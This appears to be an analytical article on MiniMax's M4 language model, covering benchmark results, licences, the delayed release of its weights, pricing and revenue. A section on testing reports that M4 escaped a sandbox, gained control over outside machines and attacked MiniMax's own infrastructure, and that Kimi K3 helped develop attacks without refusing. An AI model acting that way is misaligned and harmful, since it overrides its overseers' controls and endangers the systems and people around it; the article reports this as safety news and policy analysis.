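M4 scores 47 on the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of test results that Artificial Analysis calculates for hundreds of models. *Open-Weights Coding Leader*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that M2 scored 61 in October 2025. M4 is still much stronger than M2. Its score is lower because Artificial Analysis keeps replacing the tests in the index with harder ones. M3, for example, scored 55 in June 2026, but was later listed at 29 and has 19 on the version used for M4.

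Scores are comparable only within the same version of a test. When a developer runs the tests itself, the result also depends on the scaffold, the time limit and the model that grades the answers.

### What the main tests measure

- **SWE-bench Verified** has 500 real bug reports from Python projects on GitHub, which people checked for fairness. The model has to write a fix for each.
- **SWE-bench Pro** is a harder test of the same kind, with larger changes to more complex programs.
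- **Terminal-Bench** sets tasks on a computer's command line, and a program checks whether the model completed them.
- **FrontierCode** asks for changes to open-source projects. Tests and a judge model check the result, and a change that fails any essential check scores zero.
- **SWE-Marathon** consists of 20 very long programming jobs, such as reproducing a whole library or cloning an application.
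- **GDPval-AA** covers professional tasks from 44 occupations in nine industries. Its ratings work like those in chess, with points for winning comparisons against other models.

SWE-bench Verified can no longer separate the best models. Claude Fable 5 leads with 95%, according to LLM Stats' *SWE-Bench Verified*. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, another DeepLearning.AI article, suggests that models' training data may have included some of the problems.

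Small differences in the set-up also affect the score. The research group Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because they don't run reliably on its computers. A model that solved 80% of the remaining 484 would score 77.4% if the 16 counted as failures. That 2.6-point difference is almost as large as the gain MiniMax reports between M2.7 and M3 on SWE-bench Pro, from 56.2 to 59.0.

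### M3's launch and its reputation

Willison noted that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked M2 as the best open-weight model when it came out. MiniMax's own scores put it close to Claude Sonnet 4. However, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that M2 used as many tokens as Grok 4, the most verbose model in its comparison, which cancelled out part of the saving from M2's low price.

MiniMax aimed higher with M3, announcing "frontier-level performance" in coding and agent work. It reported that M3 beat GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on SWE-bench Pro and came close to Claude Opus 4.7. A week later, Artificial Analysis published its own results for M3, which allow a direct comparison with M2.7.

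| Test | M2.7 | M3 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, June 2026 | 50 | 55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 28% | 37% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 87% | 93% |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 69% | 74% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 76% | 83% |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 1% | 4% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 47% | 45% |

M3 did better than M2.7 on most of these tests and finished one point ahead of its closest open-weight competitors, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which each scored 54. The improvement over M2.7 was clearest in knowledge, science and following instructions. M3 scored slightly lower than M2.7 on the only programming test in the comparison, although coding was one of M3's main selling points.

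On GDPval-AA, M3 scored about 1,670, roughly the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6 but below the frontier models GPT-5.5 (1,769) and Claude Opus 4.8 (1,890). If the ratings follow the standard Elo formula, Opus 4.8's 220-point lead means it would win about 78% of direct comparisons with M3.

M3 also had a low hallucination rate (16.1%) on a test of factual knowledge, mostly because it often declined to answer. It attempted 30.9% of the questions and got 15.0% of all questions right, so about half of its attempts were correct. Declining is better than confidently making up an answer, but it does little for a user who needs one.

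MiniMax ran most of its launch tests on its own infrastructure, often with Anthropic's Claude Code as the scaffold, and described the conditions in detail. Some of these conditions favoured M3. On two mathematics olympiads, M3 could refine its proofs in up to ten rounds, while the figures for closed models were averages over separate attempts. On a video test, MiniMax allowed up to 1,024 frames per video, but the other companies' APIs accepted at most 640. MiniMax also disclosed that M3 scored 84.6 with 512 frames, a fairer figure for comparison. M3 beat Opus 4.7 at producing vector graphics on SVG-Bench, which is MiniMax's internal test.

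M3's reputation soon suffered. 凤凰网 describes the model as a setback, and the technology blog post *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧* (橘AI, 2026) calls the period after its release MiniMax's darkest hour. M3's results in later tests explain some of the disappointment. According to IT之家, it failed nearly every task in two newer terminal benchmarks.

These tests came out after M3, and a low score on a harder test does not prove that the launch figures were wrong. M3 scored 29 on the index, well above the median of 19 at the time for open-weight models of similar size. It looks weak mainly compared with what MiniMax had promised.

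### M4 in independent tests

Artificial Analysis published its first results for M4 on 5 December, two days after the launch. They are the best available comparison of M4 with M3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, because Artificial Analysis ran the same versions of the tests on all three. The table uses the figures reported by IT之家.

| Test | M3 | M4 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index 5.0.2 | 19 | 47 | 47 |
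| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 2% | 56% | 68% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Below 1% | 43% | – |
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | – | 33% | 25% |

A moderate improvement in reliability could produce the rise from 2% to 56% on Terminal-Bench, even without a new kind of ability. If a task takes 100 steps and every step has to succeed, a model that gets each step right 96% of the time will complete about 2% of such tasks. At 99.4% per step, it will complete about 55%. In real tasks, an agent can notice and correct some errors, but small differences in reliability still lead to large differences in completion rates when tasks are long. The completion rate is the relevant figure for someone who wants to hand a whole job to an agent.

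Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists weights of 15% each for FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science and 10% for Terminal-Bench in version 5.0 of the index. If version 5.0.2 uses the same weights, the two Terminal-Bench tests account for about 12 of the 28 points that M4 gained over M3. Much of the progress is therefore in work that involves running commands, reading the output and trying again, which is what MiniMax had trained for.

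M4 and Kimi tied on the index but have different strengths. After weighting, M4's eight-point lead on FrontierCode is worth 1.2 index points, and Kimi's 12-point lead on Terminal-Bench is worth the same, so the two leads offset each other. The better choice for a developer depends on the kind of work, since M4 did better at changing existing programs and Kimi at command-line tasks.

M4 also beat GLM-5.4 (28%) and Qwen4 Max (26%) on FrontierCode. The test has 132 tasks, so M4's lead over GLM-5.4 is about seven tasks, and a different selection could narrow or remove it. But Artificial Analysis lists FrontierCode's tasks as private, whereas Terminal-Bench's are public, so M4's lead on FrontierCode is less likely to come from having seen the tasks in training.

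Artificial Analysis ranks M4 41st of 99 models with an average price above one dollar per million tokens, and its score is four points above the median for that group. 橘AI ranks it 12th overall, behind 11 closed models. Artificial Analysis may count several versions or reasoning settings of the same model separately, which could explain the difference in rank.

The index does not measure some of what MiniMax emphasises in M4, such as building 3D scenes and designing web pages. It consists mainly of English text tasks, and Artificial Analysis tests image input and other languages separately.

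### First place on 27 of 30 tests

MiniMax's own comparison is more favourable. M4 came first among open-weight models on 27 of the 30 tests in MiniMax's technical report, and Kimi K3.1 Pro led on the other three. The tests cover agent programming, scientific research and systems engineering, general agent skills, chip design, and finance and business, according to 财新网.

Four of the comparisons in the report are uneven:

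- On Code Arena, M4 has a score from an automatic evaluation, while the other models' scores come from human votes.
- On OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, the score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from a different set of tasks.
- On two finance tests, MiniMax used its own M3.1 Flash to grade the answers.

In an arena, people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. An automatic evaluator is designed to reach the same verdicts, but it may reward different qualities, such as an elaborate design that a person would find distracting. Even if the two kinds of score agree closely on average, they can differ for a particular model. M4's Code Arena position therefore can't be treated as equal to the others until it has human votes. 橘AI reports that M4 ranks first among open models in Arena's coding and agent categories, but those rankings may rest on the same automatic evaluation.

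The finance tests may favor M4 because a judge model may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own, and the judge, M3.1 Flash, probably shares training data and stylistic habits with M4. MiniMax had earlier used M2.7 to grade M3 on a test of banking tasks. Using one judge for all models keeps the grading consistent, but it doesn't remove a bias toward one family of models. MiniMax could easily check for this bias by having an unrelated model grade the same answers.

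M4's lead over other open models in MiniMax's selection of tests doesn't depend on the uneven comparisons. The OSWorld mismatch affects only the comparison with a closed model. Excluding Code Arena and the two finance tests leaves 27 tests, and M4 would still lead on 24 of them even if it had won all three of the excluded tests.

A better reason for caution is that MiniMax chose the 30 tests, several of which may measure similar skills. Counting wins also gives a half-point lead the same weight as a 20-point lead. Artificial Analysis chose its nine tests without regard to M4 and found M4 level with Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the evidence so far, the two models are about equally good overall, with M4 ahead on more of the tasks that MiniMax considers important.

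Calling M4 "open" is also premature while its weights remain unpublished, because companies cannot yet run it on their own servers. Artificial Analysis handled the same problem with M3 by calling it, in a headline, the leading open-weight model "once the weights are released". The label matters for the rival too, since Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* classed that model as proprietary under an earlier version of the index.

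### Speed and early trials

Artificial Analysis found that M4 generated 143 million tokens to complete the Intelligence Index tests, twice the median of 71.1 million for comparable models. It took an average of 16.9 minutes per task, compared with a median of 12.9. M4 generates 146 tokens per second, so its speed does not explain the delay. It typically takes 57 seconds to start its answer, long enough to write about 8,000 tokens of reasoning at that speed.

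M4 also processed 13.9 billion input tokens during the tests, about 97 for every token it wrote, because agents resend their history at each step.

橘AI noticed the same slowness in two days of use. Web pages usually took at least ten minutes. The blog rated M4's work on a skiing game above that of OpenAI's Sol but below that of Claude Opus 5.5. It found M4's web designs distinctive and somewhat showy, much better than those of DeepSeek's Flash model but clearly behind those of Claude Fable.

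The technology outlet 智东西 had early access to M4 and asked it for a virtual 3D office, which M4 produced in a single attempt (*重回牌桌，手握王炸，MiniMax用M4打了翻身仗*, 2026). The article also describes two comparisons by users. In one, M4 animated a gingerbread figure from dough to finished biscuit, while Claude Opus 5.6 produced only a few lumps of dough. In the other, M4 and GPT-6.2 Astra each built a pixel-art volleyball game. M4 took 89 minutes and cost $1.97, while Astra took 51 minutes and cost $12.28.

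Such trials show what a model's work looks like, but they are poor evidence for a ranking. A Claude Opus model did better than M4 on the skiing game, while a newer Claude Opus model did far worse than M4 on the gingerbread animation. A single attempt can go wrong for reasons that would not recur, and people are more likely to share surprising results. The volleyball comparison fits the wider measurements better because M4 was cheap and slow in both, but it doesn't establish which game was better.

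### The distance to the leading closed models

The gap is clearest in long programming tasks. On FrontierCode-AA 2.0, M4 scored 33.0 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 48.8, according to MiniMax's technical report. The difference is about 21 of the 132 tasks, too many to explain by an unlucky selection of tasks. Artificial Analysis also measured 33% for M4.

On SWE-Marathon, M4 scored 44.0, compared with 73.3 for a closed competitor. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) describes tasks with a median of 2,347 steps, which also include training models and speeding up algorithms. To prevent cheating, the benchmark combines several kinds of checks with an agent that examines the finished work. The 29-point gap is large, but it corresponds to only about six of the benchmark's 20 tasks, so its exact size is uncertain. The gap is in the same direction as on FrontierCode and suggests that M4's disadvantage may grow as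 tasks get longer.

MiniMax places M4 at the frontier of "Chinese and open-source models" but does not claim to have caught up with the best foreign closed models, and 财新网 noted that a gap remains. IT之家 reported that Ryan Lee, MiniMax's head of developer relations, would not promise that M4.1 would beat Claude Opus 5.5, only that it would come closer.

At the partner event on 6 December, Yan called M4 probably the best model in China but said that, internally, it had perhaps earned only 50 points. He did not name a test or a scale. He was judging how far M4 falls short of the company's aims, and the similarity to the index score of 47 is a coincidence. 凤凰网 quotes him as calling M4's progress only a starting point. The independent results support both parts of his assessment. M4 has brought MiniMax back among the leading Chinese developers, but the best closed models still complete considerably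 more of the hardest tasks.

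## Licences and access to the weights

MiniMax calls M4 open source, but a developer can open a model in three separate ways. It can publish the weights, so others can download and run the model. It can let them use the weights commercially without asking permission or paying. And it can publish the training data and code, which outsiders would need to rebuild the model or examine what it learned from.

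MiniMax published the weights of every language model from MiniMax-01 to M3.1 Flash, but it has changed its position on commercial use several times. It has not released most of its training material. Its technical reports describe how it collected and filtered text, but not in enough detail for anyone to retrain M2, which used 29.2 trillion tokens. The code it has released, such as the MSA kernels and MFlashKV, mainly helps others run models efficiently.

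### What the licences allow

MiniMax wrote its own licence for MiniMax-01. Businesses could use the model for free, but companies with more than 100 million monthly users needed separate permission, and nobody could use it to improve a competing language model. MiniMax released M1 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use and whose main condition is that users keep the copyright notices.

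M2's page on Hugging Face first listed the short, permissive MIT licence. MiniMax then changed the label to "modified-mit" in a commit titled *Update LICENSE*. nnewstech's blog post *MiniMax Releases M2.7 Model* (2026) says the modification requires commercial users to credit MiniMax. ScanCode LicenseDB's *MiniMax MIT Variant 2025* reproduces the wording from an early version of M2.7's repository. Under that wording, a company that uses the software in a commercial product must display the model's name prominently on the product's user interface, and the other terms are those of the ordinary MIT licence.

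M2.5's repository contains a longer licence for the model itself, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces as *MiniMax Model License M2.5*. For M2.7, MiniMax switched to the *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026*, also reproduced in LicenseDB.

| | Modified MIT (M2) | Model licence (M2.5) | Final licence (M2.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free commercial use | Yes | Yes | No |
| Credit | Model's name on the product's user interface | A notice file with every redistributed copy | "Built with MiniMax M2.7" on a website, interface or documentation, for commercial use |
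| Permission | Not needed | Not needed | Written authorisation before any commercial use |
| Revenue limit | None | None | None; permission is needed at any revenue |
| Banned uses | None listed | Nine groups, including military use | Five groups, including military use |

M2.5's licence also bans harassment, unauthorised use of personal data, and fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights. M2.7's list leaves these out but keeps the bans on harming minors, malicious disinformation, discrimination and illegal content.

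Some other conditions in M2.5's licence could matter more to a company than the list of bans. A user who sues MiniMax, claiming that the model or its output infringes their intellectual property, loses the licence on the day they file. MiniMax can also end the licence if a user breaks its terms, and the user must then delete the model. Disputes go to arbitration in Singapore. nnewstech describes the earlier M2 models generally as "Modified MIT", so a cautious company would credit M2.5 on its user interface and include the notice file.

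MiniMax called M3 open source at launch, but that does not necessarily mean businesses may use it for free, as the dispute over M2.7 had shown two months earlier.

### The dispute over M2.7

M2.7's licence defines commercial use broadly, to include selling a service that relies on the model, using the model through an API in a business, and deploying a modified version for profit. Personal use, non-commercial research and education remain free.

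The M2.7 licence lists self-hosted coding and application development among the free personal uses, but it also restricts any use "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation". These terms clearly allow a student to run M2.7 at home to write a free app and require a cloud company that charges for access to get permission. It is less clear whether a freelance programmer needs permission to use M2.7 on a home computer to write software for a paying client. Developers asked MiniMax about cases like this soon after the release.

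Many of them were angry, partly because MiniMax had initially called these terms a modified MIT licence. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, the most widely accepted one, rules out licences that exclude business use. Critics on Hugging Face accused MiniMax of borrowing the MIT name for a proprietary licence. A MiniMax representative conceded that the name had been a poor choice and changed it.

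A developer in the NVIDIA forum thread *MiniMax M2.5 released (not available on HuggingFace as of now)* complained that the repository had contained a proper licence until moments before the release. The early version reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB supports this, although MiniMax had named the file LICENSE-CODE, so it may have covered only the code, with a separate licence planned for the weights. Even then, the final terms were stricter than before, because M2.5's model licence had also allowed commercial use.

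The same developer warned that anyone who made money from M2.7's output could be sued. This goes further than the licence, which restricts use of the software and derived works but does not mention output. A company that sells a program written by M2.7 might still fall under the ban if MiniMax considered using the model to write it commercial use.

### Longer waits for the weights

MiniMax released the weights of MiniMax-01, M1 and M2 together with the models. The weights of M2.5 followed within about a day, and users started the NVIDIA forum thread while they waited. The delay grew to 24 days for M2.7, but before M4 it had been getting shorter, falling to ten days for M3 and four for M3.1 Flash.

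MiniMax has set no date for releasing M4's weights, because the timing depends on its internal and third-party safety evaluations. 爱范儿 reported on launch day that the open release would come in several weeks. On 4 December, the model's repository contained the technical report and a notice that the weights would follow, but no weights or licence. Customers could use M4 only through MiniMax's API, including via the OpenRouter marketplace, or through MiniMax's subscription and coding products.

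### What M4 did in testing

The company's main concern is hacking. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article for the state-run Global Times, lists what MiniMax says M4 did during its reinforcement learning and evaluation:

- It broke modern encryption schemes that had passed peer review and had no publicly reported breaks.
- It found and fixed many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source programs.
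- It combined several flaws to escape from a sandbox, gain greater control over outside machines and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure.

After the last of these findings, MiniMax strengthened its internal security. The Russian news site SecurityLab reported this under a headline about an AI so dangerous that it attacked its own developers. Ma described an ability that M4 had demonstrated, but did not say whether testers had told it to attack those systems. This matters because a model that attacks on request requires controls on its users, but one that attacks on its own initiative also endangers people who use it in good faith.

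MiniMax had already published similar research on 20 November, in which an unreleased model called MIM found new flaws in several encryption schemes and turned theoretical attacks into practical ones, according to CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026). One of the schemes, COLM, had won an international design competition. MIM also solved 55 previously unsolved puzzles in a public challenge based on the McEliece encryption system. MiniMax stressed that these were research and competition designs, not everyday standards such as AES and RSA. It published the attack code but not the model, although qualified researchers can request access.

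### The Cyber edition and the evaluations

MiniMax offers M4 in a public version, with some cybersecurity abilities reduced, and a Cyber edition. The Cyber edition is only for approved security research institutions, which Ma describes as a limited group of "compliant domestic" ones. A Chinese university laboratory might therefore get access, but the foreign maintainers of an open-source program probably would not, even if M4 had found a flaw in it.

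Coverage of the launch does not identify the outside evaluators, the tests they will run or the result that would stop a release. It is also unclear whether the evaluations will cover other dangers. In the same week, DeepSeek published a policy that lists four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI systems. The policy also sets stricter safety requirements for releasing DeepSeek's most advanced models, Ma reported.

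The Chinese government may also influence the decision. Popa (2026), in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, reported that in July Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models. Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, cited policy analysts who thought regulation might change soon. In a speech that month, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but also for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded that China had not yet decided how to balance the two.

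In October, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said AI companies could continue their commercial activities as usual, and *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reported that both companies had been cleared. That was more than five weeks before M4's launch, so it does not establish that the government has approved a release of M4's weights.

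### The case for waiting

The main argument for a delay is that nobody can take back published weights. While M4 runs only on MiniMax's servers, the company can refuse requests, watch for suspicious activity and close accounts. None of these controls apply to a copy that someone else runs. Its owner can also train it further on examples of successful attacks, which may restore abilities that MiniMax had reduced.

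Kimi K3, an earlier model from Moonshot AI, is an example of a model without effective safeguards. In an outside assessment described by Forkast, K3 attempted to exploit computer systems and helped develop attacks "without pushback". The assessment used a simulated environment with no active defenders, and its measurements of K3's skill were preliminary, but its evidence that K3 did not refuse is clearer. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, so any safeguards it adds now will not reach copies that people have already downloaded.

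The German web magazine Dr. Web (2026) reported that Moonshot removed data about cyberattacks from the training material for Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to release the weights by 4 November. A model that never learned a technique is harder to use for attacks than one that learned it and was then trained to refuse. But the model may also be worse at defence, since finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same knowledge as finding it to exploit it.

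The way MiniMax built M4's restrictions determines how well they would survive a release of the weights. If M4 only refuses certain requests, a modest amount of further training could undo much of the protection. A useful evaluation would therefore need to try retraining the public version for attacks. Testing its answers to dangerous requests would show only how safe it is on MiniMax's servers, where people can already use it.

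### The case against waiting

Popa reported that Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, argues that AI security comes from openness, not barriers. M4's test results give some support to this argument, because the model can attack programs but also found and repaired serious flaws in them. If they had the weights, security teams could examine their own code without sending it to MiniMax, and independent researchers could look for weaknesses in the model that MiniMax had missed. But the version they would get has reduced cybersecurity abilities, so it would help defenders less than the test results suggest.

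Critics can also argue that holding back M4 alone may protect little, because attackers could turn to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores as high on the Intelligence Index. But that index measures general ability, and Moonshot deliberately limited its model's knowledge of attacks, so an unrestricted M4 could be considerably more dangerous despite the equal score.

The delay also means that a bank or hospital that wants to keep confidential data on its own servers cannot use M4 yet, and without a licence it can't count on being allowed to later. In the meantime, the company benefits commercially from being the only one running the model. MiniMax released M2.7 under a restrictive licence after a delay, so some suspicion is understandable.

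On balance, a few weeks' wait is reasonable for testing a model that, by its developer's account, can break out of a sandbox. The weak point is that the standard is secret. If MiniMax publishes the weights without naming the evaluators and describing their tests, outsiders will not be able to tell whether the evaluations could have stopped the release. Liu Wei, a researcher at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications quoted by Ma, sees the new caution among Chinese developers as a higher threshold for releasing models, not a retreat from open source, and M4 will be an early test of that view.

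### Who could run M4

Even with the weights, few people could run M4 at home. At 4 bits per parameter, M2.7 barely fits on a DGX Spark, a small NVIDIA desktop computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. M4's weights take up about 1,370 gigabytes at the same precision, so they would need the memory of 11 such computers.

An enthusiast could leave most of the experts on an SSD and load them as needed, but this would be very slow. At 4 bits per weight, M4 uses about 33 gigabytes of weights for each token. A fast consumer drive reads about 7 gigabytes per second, so if nearly everything came from the drive, the model would take almost five seconds to generate each token.

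A company could run M4 on three servers with eight 80-gigabyte chips each, which would hold the compressed weights and leave about 550 gigabytes for everything else. Renting them would cost about $1,200 a day at the $2.07 per chip-hour implied by the cost of M1's reinforcement learning. That price rules out most hobbyists but not a well-funded criminal group, so M4's size is only a weak safeguard against misuse.

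Because of these costs, most users would probably get an open M4 from a cloud provider instead of running it themselves. Under terms like M2's, any provider could offer M4 and compete with MiniMax on price. Under terms like M2.7's, providers would need MiniMax's written permission to charge for it, so the company could decide how much competition to allow.

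## Prices, revenue and M4's place in the business

Customers can pay for MiniMax's language models by the token through the API or buy a subscription with a usage allowance. Consumer products such as Talkie and Hailuo AI still brought in 67% of the company's revenue in 2025, according to 虎嗅网's *腰斩的MiniMax，何时见底？* (2026).

### How the revenue mix changed

MiniMax's revenue in the first half of 2026 exceeded the $79.0 million it earned in all of 2025, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

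| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer products | $21.2 million (69.7%) | $42.6 million (36.6%) |
| Model access and business services | $9.2 million (30.3%) | $73.9 million (63.4%) |
| Total revenue | $30.4 million | $116.6 million |
| Gross profit | $3.7 million | $20.8 million |
| Gross margin | 12.1% | 17.9% |
| Research and development | $124.3 million | $296.9 million |
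| Adjusted net loss | $138.7 million | $293.0 million |

Consumer revenue doubled, while revenue from model access and business services grew eightfold. Model access and business services made up 63.4% of revenue, but not all of that came from companies, because the category includes individual subscribers. 陆 (2026) points out in *M4给MiniMax续命* that the figure does not prove MiniMax has a stable base of business customers. Showing that would require information about long contracts, repeat purchases and how much revenue depends on a few large customers.

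Customers outside mainland China accounted for 60.8% of revenue, down from 71.8%. Sales abroad more than tripled, but sales in China grew more than fivefold.

MiniMax kept about 18 cents of each dollar of revenue as gross profit, which is what remains after the direct cost of providing its services. It spent $2.55 on research for each dollar of revenue, and it attributes the rise in research spending mainly to cloud computing for training. Sales and administration also contributed to the loss, since gross profit and other income covered only half their cost.

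The adjusted loss leaves out share-based pay, listing costs and changes in the value of certain financial liabilities. With those items included, the loss was $358.0 million, down from $402.2 million a year earlier. It fell because of a much smaller accounting charge, mostly because preferred shares became ordinary shares when the company listed. The adjusted loss, which more than doubled, is therefore a better guide to the business.

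Another 虎嗅网 article, *在座各位，谁还站MiniMax？* (2026), reports that MiniMax's gross margin almost halved, from 33.5%. The results filing gives 12.1% for the first half of 2025, so 33.5% probably refers to the second half of that year. If so, the margin fell after model access had become MiniMax's main business. 虎嗅网 attributes the decline to cheap subscriptions and the price war among developers.

### What the $800 million figure means

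In August, MiniMax put its annualised revenue at more than $800 million, but doubling its half-year revenue gives $233 million. 虎嗅网 reports that managers said at the results presentation that they had multiplied one week's revenue by 52. That week must have brought in about $15.4 million, compared with a weekly average of $4.5 million in the first half of the year.

Growth accounts for at least part of the gap. Revenue rose 81.8% from the first quarter to the second, which works out to an increase from about $41 million to $75 million. Customers used 20 times as many tokens in July as in January. But a promotion or a new feature can make one week's revenue unusually high, and multiplying it by 52 magnifies the effect. 虎嗅网 notes that other developers usually multiply a month's revenue by 12.

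KrASIA's *MiniMax’s ARR tops USD 150 million* reported annualised revenue for February, and the research firm Sacra puts it at $400 million by April. Sacra's figure is also higher than the accounts suggest, since that rate would produce $100 million in a quarter, a third more than MiniMax earned from April to June. Sales may have slowed after April, or the weekly figure may include prepaid subscriptions that the accounts spread over several months.

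The $800 million is therefore good evidence of rapid growth but a poor estimate of a year's revenue. If MiniMax kept up the August rate, it would bring in $400 million in half a year. About 80% of the $800 million came from the business side.

### Prices from M2 to M4

When MiniMax launched M2 in October 2025, Chinese developers were already in a price war. M2 cost half as much as Moonshot's Kimi K2 but twice as much as Tencent's Hunyuan T1, according to Caixin Global. The table gives MiniMax's international API prices per million tokens. Cached input is text that the server has already processed, such as the earlier part of an agent's session.

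| Model | Date | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2 | October 2025 | $0.30 | – | $1.20 |
| M2.5 | February 2026 | $0.15 | – | $1.20 |
| M2.7 | March 2026 | About $0.30 | – | About $1.20 |
| M3, list price at launch | June 2026 | $0.60 | $0.12 | $2.40 |
| M3, after the price cut | June 2026 | $0.30 | $0.06 | $1.20 |
| M3.1 Flash | October 2026 | $0.15 | $0.015 | $0.60 |
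| M4 | December 2026 | $0.80 | $0.05 | $3.10 |

M2's price comes from the article *MiniMax M2 opens up cheap agentic coding*, M2.5's from Sacra's *Quality per Dollar Squeezes MiniMax* and M3's list price from the directory LLM Reference. The M2.7 row is calculated from 陆's statement that M3 initially cost about twice as much as M2.7. M3's cached price after the cut is based on the assumption that MiniMax halved it along with the others.

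M3 costs twice as much for inputs above 512,000 tokens, while M3.1 Flash and M4 have flat rates. In China, M4 costs 5 yuan for new input, 20 yuan for output and 0.3 yuan for cached input, Yicai reported.

New input and output cost about 2.6 times as much on M4 as on M3 after the cut, which is close to the increase in active parameters. Cached input is cheaper on M4, even though it is a much larger model. Cached input costs a sixteenth as much as new input on M4, compared with a fifth on M3. A likely reason is that M4's cache is small and mostly stored on inexpensive drives.

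The discount matters a lot for agents because they resend their history. In one session, an agent might read a million tokens of new text, resend ten million tokens of history and write 200,000 tokens.

| | Tokens | M3, list price | M3, after the cut | M3.1 Flash | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 1 million | $0.60 | $0.30 | $0.15 | $0.80 |
| Cached input | 10 million | $1.20 | $0.60 | $0.15 | $0.50 |
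| Output | 0.2 million | $0.48 | $0.24 | $0.12 | $0.62 |
| Total | 11.2 million | $2.28 | $1.14 | $0.42 | $1.92 |

The M4 session would cost $9.42 without the cache discount. With the discount, the session costs less on M4 than on M3 at M3's original list price. The M3 columns assume that no request exceeds 512,000 tokens.

The comparison also uses the same token count for every model, but M4 generated twice as many tokens as the median comparable model in Artificial Analysis' tests. If M4 generated 400,000 tokens instead of 200,000, the session would cost $2.54.

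### The dispute over M3's prices

MiniMax launched M3 on 1 June 2026 at a list price about twice that of M2.7, with an initial 50% discount. VentureBeat reported the discounted prices as $0.30 and $1.20, and the reseller APIYI said the offer ended on 8 June.

With the launch, MiniMax also switched its developer subscriptions from call quotas to token quotas, according to 陆, although 虎嗅网 dates the change to March. Under a call quota, a request with 500 tokens counts the same as one with 500,000, even though the larger request costs MiniMax far more to process. A token quota fixes this mismatch, but customers with long agent sessions use up their allowance sooner.

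MiniMax also closed some cheap plans to new customers. The cheapest plan on sale in China went from 29 to 49 yuan a month, 虎嗅网 reported, and some users saw this as a disguised price increase. MiniMax told subscribers on its M3 page that "the price remains unchanged". Even if that was true of the monthly fee, customers might still not know how much work it would buy.

On 5 June, after users complained, MiniMax apologised. It admitted that it had not properly discussed the changes with them beforehand and had handled existing subscribers' rights badly. It also announced compensation and measures to protect those rights.

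About a week after the launch, MiniMax cut the API price by roughly half. A launch discount had already halved the price, so the cut in effect made the discount permanent, and few customers can ever have paid the full price.

JPMorgan then lowered its rating from overweight to neutral and its share price target from HK$1,100 to HK$400. Citi cut its target in July and expressed concern about M3's reception, customer retention and MiniMax's strategy for making money from the model. MiniMax gave up the price increase too early to learn much about whether customers would keep paying the prices it originally planned, and 陆 concludes that it has yet to prove they will.

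The subscriptions themselves were extremely cheap for heavy users. DataNorth's *MiniMax launches M3* lists three monthly plans:

| Plan | Price | Allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Plus | $20 | About 1.7 billion tokens |
| Max | $50 | About 5.1 billion tokens |
| Ultra | $120 | About 9.8 billion tokens |

A Plus subscriber who used the whole allowance would pay about 1.2 cents per million tokens, a fifth of M3's price for cached input after the cut. Through the API, the same tokens would cost at least $102. Many subscribers presumably use far less than their allowance, but at such prices, fast-growing subscriptions could depress the margin.

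MiniMax has since introduced another subscription, M Plan, with three tiers called Go, Explore and Build. Its published rules limit usage in each five-hour period and each week. Long contexts, deep reasoning and tasks with many steps use up the limits faster, so how much customers can do still depends on what it costs MiniMax to serve them. This time, existing Token Plan subscribers keep their price and benefits for as long as they renew, which avoids one of the mistakes MiniMax made in June.

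### M3.1 Flash as the low-price model

M3.1 Flash, released on 19 October, was MiniMax's first new language model in more than four months. Yan had told investors that the company would pursue extreme value for money, according to 财新网's *MiniMax沉寂4个多月后再发新文本模型 大幅降价抢性价比市场* (2026). The model's prices fit that strategy. In the example session, it costs 63% less than M3, close to the 70% saving that MiniMax claims for agent tasks. A different mix of tokens, or fewer tokens per task, could explain the gap between the two figures.

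Before the launch, developers used an early version under the name Space Bunny without knowing who had made it. It led daily usage on the coding tool OpenCode in September, with 6.8 trillion tokens on 24 September, according to EconoTimes' *MiniMax Releases M3.1 Flash After Space Bunny Leads OpenCode Usage* (2026). MiniMax puts Space Bunny's total usage while it was anonymous at more than 200 trillion tokens.

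These numbers show that developers found the model useful, but this much usage would bring in surprisingly little money. At M3.1 Flash's prices and with the example session's mix of tokens, 200 trillion tokens would bring in about $7.5 million, half of what MiniMax earned in the August week on which it based its $800 million figure.

MiniMax also has to compete with other companies that run M3.1 Flash. By 23 October, four were selling it, according to ModelIndex.ai's *MiniMax M3.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Three charged the same price as MiniMax. The fourth, InferenceNet, charged less, at $0.10 for input and $0.55 for output, and ran the model with 4-bit numbers. Since only one provider undercut MiniMax, MiniMax's price probably left little room to go lower.

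### The shares from January to December

MiniMax's shares rose after it announced the new model, then fell on 20 October to HK$168.3, the lowest price until then since the listing. Two days later, they closed below their IPO price.

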